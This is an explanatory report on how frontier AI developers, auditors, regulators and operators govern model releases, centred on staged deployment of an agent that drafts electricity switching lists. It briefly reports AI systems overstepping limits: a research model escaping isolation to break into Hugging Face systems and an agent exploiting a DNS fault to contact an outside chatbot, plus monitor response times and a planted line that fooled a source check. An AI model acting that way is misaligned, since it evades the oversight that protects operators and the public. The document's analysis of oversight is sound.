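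AI developers have endorsed safety cases more readily than they have produced them. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by trial and feedback). OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubted that it could make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability. Nobody has failure rates for a new model comparable to those a nuclear engineer can look up for a type of valve.

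### OpenAI's reviews between stages

In July 2026 a research model at OpenAI got past the controls that isolated it from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its requirements for training, testing and release. It described the new requirements on 18 November in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which divides the handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

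During research, OpenAI relies mostly on isolation and monitoring because it does not trust the model's training to prevent harm. Much of the isolation is removed when staff start using the model, which can then reach the internet, the company's source code and internal Slack messages. Before staff use begins, OpenAI tests whether the model evades security restrictions and whether monitors can follow what it is doing. It also replays records of past coding work to see how the new model would behave. Before public release, it runs further tests, publishes the results in a "system card", re-examines warnings from the period of staff use and, for its most capable models, brings in outside testers.

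In September, an OpenAI research agent used a fault in the system that translates internet addresses to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this does not shorten the time people take to decide whether to give that order.

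Reviews before staff use can also pass a model that they should have held back. OpenAI paused internal access to a long-running model after monitored use revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed, and had restored limited access by 22 July (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). Monitored internal use caught the problem in that case, but it put OpenAI's own staff and systems at risk.

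OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) gives the company's leadership the authority to accept or reject safeguards recommended by the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company leaders. A board committee oversees those decisions and can halt a release. In court testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it had formally requested delays to models twice. Outsiders do not know which models those were or what changed during the delays.

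Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August, when Astra was approaching its highest cyber threshold. The new monitoring alone added about 20% to computing costs, which suggests that the company was not simply loosening its rules. Even so, a threshold is less of a constraint if the company can change it when a model gets close.

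### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Company safety policies have much in common. METR, a research group that tests models, surveyed them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include conditions for halting development and some form of internal and external oversight. The companies differ more in who makes the decision. The comparison below uses the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

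| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Company leadership, on the advisory group's recommendation | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | A corporate governance body |
| On what threshold | "High" ability requires safeguards before release; "Critical" requires them during development too | Four descriptions of dangerous ability, with no fixed test for any of them | "Critical capability levels"; reaching one calls for a safety case before general release |
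| Who can object | The board's safety committee can delay or halt a release | The board and a separate trust must approve some risk reports; staff can report breaches of the policy | The governance body can find the safety case inadequate |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates most of the written analysis from individual releases. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and the riskiest internal ones. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report. Employees have no vote on a release, but they can report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer also go to a board member.

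The strictest checks apply only in unusual cases. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps oversee the company, must approve a report if Anthropic's decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that competitors pose similar risks anyway. An outside review is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits important information. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a governance research group, calls the "highly capable" condition a very high bar. A model could meet it, for example, by being able to replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at no more than five times the cost. In April, Anthropic (2026) also gave the Trust the power to request a review.

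Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if careful companies stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replies that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points have merit, but the policy now gives customers a weaker guide to what Anthropic will do.

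Two of Anthropic's four thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one covers AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one covers automated research. The company held back Mythos Preview because of the risk of hacking, which none of the thresholds covers. The decision shows that Anthropic will act cautiously without a rule, and that an outsider could not have predicted this by reading the rules.

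### Four levels of outside audit

A company that reviews its own model can leave out unfavorable findings. An outside audit reduces that risk, but how much depends on what the auditors can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how far to trust it. The costs below are their rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What auditors can see | What they could conclude | What they could miss |
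|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; selected documents; written statements from the company | They found no glaring problem in this system | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; decision records and past incidents; staff in several departments | The company followed its own release rules in the areas they sampled | Problems elsewhere; long-running concealment |
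| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Every model in full; any process or decision; continuing access to relevant internal messages | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by separate teams | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it is trying to cheat | Methods of evasion that no expert has thought of |

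At AAL-1, auditors take most of what the company tells them on trust. At AAL-2, they repeat some of its tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. AAL-3 also requires somebody other than the audited company to pay the auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible by early 2027 with enough investment, and AAL-4 by the end of that year.

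OpenAI's latest programme still limits outside assessors' access. In September, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that the assessors had narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list.

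OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. The programme falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. Assessors get access to sensitive internal tools and models, which goes beyond an ordinary AAL-1 test. But AAL-2 calls for interviews across several departments, and an auditor who can speak only to approved people will have trouble learning how decisions are really made.

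Staff at Apollo, METR and Transluce helped write the AAL proposal. They understand auditing well, and their organisations stand to gain if developers buy more of it. Six developers have agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December, but they have yet to show how much access those auditors will get, which will matter more than how many they hire.

### Auditors inside the company

Banks and listed companies also employ internal auditors, who examine controls and report directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how a frontier developer might do the same. Auditors could examine the model, for example by checking whether tests of dangerous abilities are valid. They could also examine the systems around it, such as access controls and logging, or how the company makes decisions, including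 whether anybody can override a release check.

Findings about a model go out of date fastest, because attackers invent new jailbreaks and developers keep changing the model. They also cost the most to produce and are the most likely to delay a release. Findings about governance are cheaper and stay current longer, but a company with good governance may still release a dangerous model. Gomez and colleagues therefore see value in combining the levels. They also favour a mixed team, with a permanent chief auditor inside the company and outside specialists who see sensitive material only when they need it.

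The usual annual audit cycle would be too slow. Gomez and colleagues cite an average of about 110 days between major releases, so a company that audits once a year would release about three models between audits. Quarterly or continuous checks would keep up better, but they would more often interrupt the safety staff whose work the auditors examine. The proposed design is based on auditing practice elsewhere and does not yet include evidence that internal audit makes AI releases safer.

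### How the companies' frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the commitments in 12 developers' safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, taken from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and governs the whole process. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, they published a score, supporting quotations and suggestions for improvement.

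Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved science. The gap between the median and this combined best practice was widest in governance, at 20% against 75%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic described in detail an executive responsible for risk, and no company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for decisions as serious as pausing development.

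These percentages measure what companies have written down, and a company may do more or less than that. The researchers scored the presence of commitments more than their quality. The scoring also required judgement, and SaferAI staff helped to write the framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly reflects distance from SaferAI's own ideal. Anthropic's 34% predates its rewritten policy. The list of missing commitments is more useful to an operator than the ranking, because the operator can raise them with a supplier before signing a contract.

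### What the law makes developers write

California, New York and the European Union now turn some of these voluntary documents into legal duties. Apart from deadlines for reporting incidents, their main requirements before release are these:

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
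| Main target | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, on much the same definition as California's | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Documents | A public safety framework, and a transparency report when a new model comes out | A public safety framework and transparency reports | A safety framework and a Model Report, both for the EU's AI Office |
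| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's transparency report covers a model's intended uses and restrictions and, according to the AI news site TensorFeed, summarizes the developer's assessment of catastrophic risk. Large developers must describe the role of any outside evaluators, but the law does not require them to hire any. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that the legislature wanted to generate evidence for later rules, so it trusted companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies ways to verify what they report. Ziosi also notes that New York and Illinois have since taken a similar approach.

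California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a developer can lower its risk of fines by promising less. Stelling and colleagues add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A company whose framework commits it to "consider" a pause could probably comply by discussing one at a meeting.

The EU's Code of Practice requires more of the companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, but it is the simplest way to show compliance with the AI Act's binding duties. The safety and security chapter requires a company to explain in its Model Report why the risks of releasing a model are acceptable, which comes close to a safety case. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluation in most cases. Its eighth commitment, as Gomez and colleagues describe it, requires a company to make somebody responsible for assuring the board that its risk management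 is adequate. An internal auditor could do that job.

A company can use one document for both California and the EU. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers models released to the public and, in some cases, models used internally that might circumvent oversight. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews at least every six months whether the Model Reports for its most capable models need updating. It must also revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or new integrations increase the risk.

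### Why an operator needs its own case

All of these papers concern catastrophe. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed danger, such as help with making weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model that evades its developer's control. The EU's Code concentrates on weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and large-scale manipulation. Neither covers a missing earthing point that kills two line workers or a wrong dose in one hospital. A developer can meet every duty in the table and still sell a model that regularly drops items from long lists.

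Product safety standards instead start by asking what a product is for, who will use it and where, and then how likely it is to hurt somebody. Ziosi and colleagues give the medical device standard as an example, and note that most standards for managing AI risk were written when each system had a narrow purpose. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot answer these questions for every customer, but the electricity company can for its own agent.

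The company can still use the developer's documents. If a transparency report rules out the intended use, the company can stop there. An AAL-2 audit could support the company's assumption that the supplier's stated safeguards exist and that the tested model is the one on sale. But neither document can provide the figures of 6 faulty drafts in 1,200 and 6 missed omissions in 120, which the company has to measure itself. A hospital using the same model to summarise patients' records would be making a different claim and would need different figures to support it.

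## How an operator brings a model into a critical system

The electricity company's 1,200 shadow jobs and its trial with engineers were two steps in a longer process. An operator starts by defining the task and ends, if all goes well, with an agent in use at every site. At each step the agent is exposed to more of the real work and can do more damage, so the operator should decide beforehand which results would return the agent to the previous step.

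CISA, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies recommend a similar order for AI in industrial equipment. Operators should begin on infrastructure built for testing, then move to realistic systems outside production, with real hardware attached. They should put the AI into production only after that, and even then for "additional testing". The agencies also tell operators to set thresholds for reverting to systems without AI.

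### Six stages and the way back

The thresholds in this example are invented, and another operator would choose different ones.

| Stage | Entry condition | Measure watched | Trigger for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the task and its limits | A named manager owns the task, and no simpler tool would do it | Share of past jobs that fall inside the limits | Staff start giving the agent jobs outside the limits |
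| Offline tests on local data | Written limits; old jobs that the supplier has never seen | Lists that lack a safety step; spread of answers over repeated runs | More than 1 faulty list in 100 |
| Shadow running | The complete agent passes the offline tests | Faulty drafts on live jobs, beside the engineers' own lists | Twice as many faults as in the offline tests |
| Advice with human approval | Managers accept the safety case | Faults that engineers miss, including planted ones | Engineers miss more than 1 planted fault in 10 |
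| Limited action at a few sites | Staff can undo every permitted action and have rehearsed working without the agent | Actions outside the limits; minutes needed to stop and undo them | One serious action outside the limits |
| Wider use | Enough hours at the first sites to reveal the faults that matter | The same measures at each site; faults that hit several sites at once | A new model version, a new tool or a breach at any site |

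The agencies advise operators to check first whether an established tool would do the job, and to write down what counts as success. Operators are tempted to rush this definition step because it produces nothing to show. In the agencies' fictional example, a company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the system must cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. Setting such targets in advance keeps a company from redefining success later to fit the results. For the switching agent, the definition might limit it to planned work on overhead lines, excluding storm repairs and underground cables.

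During shadow running, nobody acts on the agent's drafts, and the engineers must not see them, or their own lists will start to resemble the agent's. Afterwards a reviewer compares the two lists for each job, preferably without knowing who wrote which, because sometimes the engineer will be the one who forgot the earthing point. Shadow running takes experts' time, and for months the company gets only information from it.

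The switching agent should remain limited to giving advice that a person must approve, because its safety case depends on having no connection to the switches. The company might let another agent act by itself, such as one that notifies customers of planned outages, because a second message can correct a wrong one. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the controls an acting agent needs, including narrow permissions, a way to roll back its actions and a way for a person to take over. Rollback works only for reversible effects, such as the deletion of a file, and not for an electric shock.

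### Evidence from hospitals and banks

Hospitals call shadow running a silent trial. At Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, Jethro Kwong and colleagues (2022) ran one on a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. The model had scored 0.90 in development on the same kind of ranking measure as in *EvalDetectBench*, where guessing earns 0.5. On new patients it scored 0.50, but clinicians couldn't see its predictions, so the failure affected nobody's treatment. The team found that the patients' ages, the balance of left and right kidneys and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

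Hundreds of US hospitals were already using a sepsis model from Epic, which sells patient record software, when Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) at the University of Michigan found that it performed worse than Epic had reported. Across 38,455 hospital stays, the model's area under the ROC curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

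Both were predictive models that output a single number, which a hospital can compare with what later happened to the patient. A list of fourteen switching steps can't be checked so simply, so a silent trial of a language model takes more work per case. The Toronto result still applies, because a change in image format or in the mix of cases can also worsen a large model's performance.

Banks have published descriptions of their practice but hardly any numbers. In July 2026 the Bank of England set up a forum where the UK's most important banks and market infrastructures discuss their use of frontier AI for cyber defence (Bank of England, *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)*). The Bank's *Frontier AI* (2026), a first account of those discussions, reports that firms generally regard putting a model straight into a live network as higher risk, particularly without its cyber guardrails,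 so they are trying out isolated environments, some of them close copies of production. Some scanning systems use several specialised agents that each look for a different type of flaw and compare findings before a person sees any.

Some firms told the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) that they start with small deployments to find out whether the organisation can cope. These deployments showed where checking stalled, who was responsible for each repair and whether the normal process for changing software could handle more repairs. Firms also told the FCA that the value they got depended less on the model than on the tools, controls and people around it.

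These accounts are credible descriptions of what careful firms do, but they rest on what the firms chose to report about themselves. Neither authority reports how many flaws were found, false alarms raised or incidents avoided, so the accounts don't show whether a sandbox or a small first deployment made anyone safer.

### How long each stage has to last

Suppose an agent has a fault that appears at random, on average once in 10,000 operating hours. The chance that a trial reveals it at least once is:

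1 − e^(−rate × hours)

Ten sites running day and night for two weeks give 3,360 hours. The exponent is then −0.336, so the trial has about a 28.5% chance of revealing the fault. A hundred sites give 33,600 hours in the same two weeks, which raises the chance to about 97%.

A clean trial at ten sites is not enough reason to expand to a hundred, because the agent could still have this fault. If it does, the fault would occur about 88 times across the hundred sites in the first year.

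An operator can decide how long to test based on the rarest fault it can't tolerate. To have a 95% chance of seeing that fault at least once, it needs to test for about three times the average interval between the fault's appearances. The calculation is the same as for tests that find no faults.

| Average interval between appearances | One site | Ten sites | A hundred sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 18 weeks | 12.5 days | 30 hours |
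| 10,000 hours | 3.4 years | 18 weeks | 12.5 days |
| 100,000 hours | 34 years | 3.4 years | 18 weeks |

A stage should therefore last for a set number of operating hours, because the hours collected in a two-week pilot depend on the number of sites. Only hours in which the agent is working count. If the switching agent drafts lists for two hours a day, ten sites collect 280 hours in two weeks, and the chance of seeing the fault drops below 3%. Staff also have to notice the fault when it occurs. If they recognise it half the time, the 28.5% chance of catching it falls to about 15.5%.

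Adding more sites to a shadow run does not make up for a missing season. A fault that appears only during ice storms will not show up in July, even at a thousand sites, so a grid operator needs at least one winter of shadow running or a good set of past winter jobs to test the model on.

Once the agent can act, any fault that a trial reveals also affects the system. This fault would occur three or four times on average in the hundred-site trial. It is much better to collect the hours in shadow running, at as many sites as the operator can review, and to keep the acting stage small. Shadow running doesn't reveal faults that the agent's own actions cause, such as two agents repeatedly undoing each other's changes, so the operator has to find those at the first sites where the agent acts.

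### When approval becomes a formality

The advice stage depends on a person catching the agent's mistakes, but critics object that people stop checking, and the evidence for this is strong. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced readers chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 45.5% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced readers were correct only about 20% of the time when the suggestion was wrong.

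In an earlier review of computerised advice, mostly in medicine, Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012) estimated that wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. People can also err by ignoring advice. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, many of which were irrelevant to the patient.

The electricity company's safety case would fail if its engineers missed errors as often as the radiologists in the mammogram study. The engineers missed 5% of planted omissions in a trial where they knew someone was watching. If they missed 54.5%, as the experienced radiologists did with wrong suggestions, the estimate would rise from one unsafe list in 4,000 to one in about 370. Even with the conventional program that catches nine in ten missing steps, it would be one in about 3,700, which is worse than the one in 6,700 for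 lists written by hand. The 54.5% figure is probably too pessimistic, because choosing a category for a faint shadow is harder than looking for an earthing point, but the company will not know its engineers' real miss rate unless it keeps measuring it.

An operator can measure how often its reviewers catch a model's errors by planting faults in ordinary work. Airport X-ray machines already insert images of weapons into scans of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. An electricity company that uses a model to draft switching lists could put an omission into one draft in fifty and record whether the engineer catches it before signing. A program would block the planted list after signature so that it never reaches the people at the switches. At 5,000 lists a year, this gives 100 measurements, which is enough to detect a fall in the catch rate from 95% to 80%, but the company could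 easily miss a fall to 92%.

The company can also ask engineers to write down the earthing points before they open the draft, so that at least the most dangerous part of the check stays independent of it. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. A manager who won't allow that time should stop claiming that a human checks every list. If the catch rate keeps falling, the company should return the agent to shadow running.

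### When the supplier changes the model

An operator can complete every stage and then find that its supplier has replaced the model. Developers commonly offer a general model name that points to the newest version, along with dated versions that stay fixed. Unless the operator chooses a dated version, which is called pinning, the agent may run on a different model from one day to the next.

Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On a set of coding problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall occurred because the June version added formatting marks around its code that a person would ignore but a computer could not run. A switching agent could fail in the same way if a new model numbered its steps in a format the checking program did not recognise, even if the steps themselves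 had improved.

Pinning keeps the model's weights the same, but the software around them can still change. For instance, Fable 5 came back in July with a new classifier. In September 2025 Anthropic disclosed that three infrastructure faults had degraded some of Claude's answers over several weeks, and that in the worst hour one of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Pinning a version would not have protected customers from these faults. Developers also eventually retire old versions, so pinning mainly gives operators time to test the next one.

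The operator can rerun its offline tests on the new version, but a small rerun can easily miss a real difference. If the old version leaves out a safety step in 0.5% of drafts and the new one does so in 1%, the operator would need about 4,700 jobs on each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test, and it has only 1,200. It can learn more from those jobs by giving the same ones to both versions and having engineers examine only the drafts that differ. It can then run the new version in shadow while the old one stays in use. The supplier has to keep both versions available for a while to allow this, and the operator should settle that in the contract.

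Access can also end without notice, as it did for Fable 5's customers in June 2026. An operator can guard against this with a second supplier. Firms in the Bank of England's discussions use an orchestration layer to route tasks among several models, partly to avoid early dependence on a single vendor. But the routing software can itself fail, and the second model needs its own tests and safety case. A second model also helps little if it runs at the same cloud host or if the same government order covers it.

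For switching instructions, the simplest fallback is an engineer who can still write the list, but that ability fades. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the introduction to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall, but the result is consistent with the agencies' warning about lost skills. The electricity company could have every engineer write some lists by hand each month. It should also work out how many lists its engineers could produce without the agent, and which planned work it would postpone if they fell behind.

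### Binding rules and advice in three sectors

In the United States, a hospital's device supplier, a bank and a grid operator face quite different rules on all this.

| Sector | Binding | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | FDA authorisation for devices that need it; a new application for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | Guidance on what a change plan should contain |
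| Banks | The general law against unsafe or unsound practices | Model-risk guidance; the OCC, Treasury and NIST frameworks |
| Industrial control | Reliability standards for important grid control systems | The December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed approach to models that change. Under a 2022 law, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan when it applies to sell a device. Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications; the method for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. The maker of a program that flags strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner, promise to release the update only if it still finds 95% of strokes in a fixed test, and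 explain what a missed stroke would mean for patients.

According to Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*, once the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without a new application for each. Some other changes still need one. The FDA's current advice on writing a plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). The advice isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may be selling a device the agency never cleared.

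The arrangement assumes that the manufacturer controls the changes. A manufacturer that builds its device on a frontier developer's hosted model can't describe changes the developer hasn't chosen yet, so it would have to pin a version or get the developer's agreement. The FDA is still working out its approach to generative AI, and in August it asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) says the framework under discussion sorts devices by how independently they act and how serious an error would be. The Chamber, a business group, supports the idea but wants refinements. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice.

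For US banks, the main text on models is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which three regulators issued in April to replace guidance from 2011. They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Under the guidance, a bank would generally validate a model before first using it. If the bank urgently needs the model sooner, it should tell those affected about the model's limitations and restrict its use or monitor it more closely. The same principles apply to a supplier's model, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

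The guidance would suit a frontier model well, but a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. The guidance creates no enforceable standards, and regulators say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor model management. Lawyers at Sullivan & Cromwell add that the excluded tools remain subject to general expectations for bank risk management.

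The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. (The title follows an executive order that renamed AI.) The framework ties the strength of controls to the consequences of failure. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents (OCC, 2026). A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that monitoring may cover average performance as well as rare events that could cause material harm, and stresses that the framework sets no requirements.

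In February the Treasury published a risk framework for financial firms, adapted from NIST's general one. *AI Is Becoming a Bank Risk-Control Problem, Not Just a Tech Experiment* (Watson, 2026) reports that NIST began a version for critical infrastructure in April and took comments until 6 October on a draft framework for testing AI systems. These frameworks are voluntary too.

Non-binding advice matters to banks because examiners use it to decide what to ask. By June, examiners had begun to raise AI in routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In September, the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A bank that ignored every framework would break no rule, but its managers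 would face a difficult examination.

The agencies say their December 2025 guidance for industrial control is voluntary, but some operators have binding duties from other sources. On the North American grid, for example, reliability standard CIP-010 requires operators to test changes to the most critical control systems before or while introducing them, in a way that limits harm. An agent that drafts lists on the office network would probably fall outside the standard.

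The guidance is most useful when an operator negotiates with a supplier. The agencies suggest asking for notice when the supplier learns that its AI can give improper advice, the ability to switch AI features off, and a version that works without a constant internet connection. They also prefer designs that send data out of the control network to the AI without giving the AI persistent access to that network. An electricity company could add a change plan modelled on the FDA's, in which the supplier states which changes it may make, how it will test them and how long the old version will stay available. A large utility might get those terms from a frontier developer, but a small one would probably have to buy through an integrator that already has them.

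## What an AI system's log has to record

Suppose the electricity company's agent has been in use for three months when a crew opens the wrong switch and cuts off power to 900 homes. An investigator will want to know what happened and in what order, which model drafted the switching list, what information and permissions it had, what it did, and who approved the result. The company can use these questions to decide which fields its log needs.

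| Question | Fields |
|---|---|
| What happened, and in what order? | Time of each event; an identifier for the session; errors, including timeouts and retries |
| Which system acted? | Identity and version of the agent; the dated model version that answered; settings, such as the amount of randomness |
| On what instructions and information? | System instructions; the user's request; everything the agent retrieved, with its source and version |
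| What did it do? | The model's output; each tool call, with its details and result |
| With whose permission? | The person or agent it was acting for; the permission it used; the result of any automatic check |
| Who approved it? | The approver, the time, any edits, and the exact version approved |
| What had changed since the last good run? | Each new model, instruction, tool or permission, and who authorised it |

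System instructions are the text that the company puts before every request to tell the agent how to behave. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed design for agent logs, also keeps the prompt that the approver saw. That would show whether the engineer had the whole list on screen or only an "approve" button. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) adds waivers, which would cover a manager's one-time permission for the agent to draft storm repairs.

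The log has to record the input the model received at each step, because an agent on a long job summarises its earlier work to save space, and the summary can leave things out. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the limits that users had set. If an engineer begins by asking the agent to leave the hospital's supply alone and the summary drops this, a log of only the first request and the final list will make it look as if the model ignored an instruction that it no longer had.

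Recording the source of retrieved data also takes care, because an attacker can write "source: approved network diagram" inside a document that the agent reads. In one study that Shah and Kathrotia describe, a single planted line stopped a simple source check from flagging most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The software around the model can prevent this by matching each result to the tool call that produced it and ignoring any statement in the text about its own source.

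### From the request to the switch

The chain below is invented, but it has every link the investigator needs. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if the file changes.

| No. | Time | Who or what acted | Record | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:05 | Engineer 117 | Asks for a list to take line 12 out of service; session 4471 opens | – |
| 2 | 14:02:06 | Agent software | Starts drafting agent 2.3 on behalf of engineer 117, with a dated model version, its settings, instructions version 31 and read-only access to three tools | 1 |
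| 3 | 14:02:11 | Drafting agent | Requests the diagram for line 12; the permission check passes | 2 |
| 4 | 14:02:12 | Diagram store | Returns diagram version 88 | 3 |
| 5 | 14:02:18 | Drafting agent | Searches the outage calendar, which returns no conflicts | 2 |
| 6 | 14:02:27 | Drafting agent | Runs the load calculation, which puts neighbouring lines at 71% of their limit | 4, 5 |
| 7 | 14:02:40 | Model | Returns draft A, with 14 steps; step 7 opens switch 214 | 4, 5, 6 |
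| 8 | 14:02:41 | Checking program | Finds no missing safety step in draft A | 7 |
| 9 | 14:09:30 | Engineer 117 | Changes step 7 to switch 241 and saves the result as list B | 7 |
| 10 | 14:09:31 | Checking program | Finds no missing safety step in list B | 9 |
| 11 | 14:11:02 | Engineer 117 | Signs list B, fingerprint 7c1e | 9, 10 |
| 12 | 08:34:50 next day | Switch operator 32 | Opens switch 241 under step 7 of list 7c1e | 11 |

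Nothing failed during this run and nobody changed a setting, so the chain contains no records of errors or configuration changes. If 214 was the right switch, record 9 shows that the engineer swapped two digits. The checking program looks only for missing steps, so it could not have detected the swap. A log of the model's traffic alone would stop at record 7.

Now suppose the engineer left step 7 alone, the draft itself named the wrong switch, and record 4 has no version number. The agent read version 88 of the diagram, which mislabelled the switch, and a clerk corrected the label the evening after the agent ran. The investigator opens the corrected diagram and concludes that the model misread it. Without the version number, the investigator can't establish what information the model had, and so can't tell whether the model or the diagram was at fault. The company might then withdraw a sound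 agent while other outdated labels continue to mislead its engineers and its checking program.

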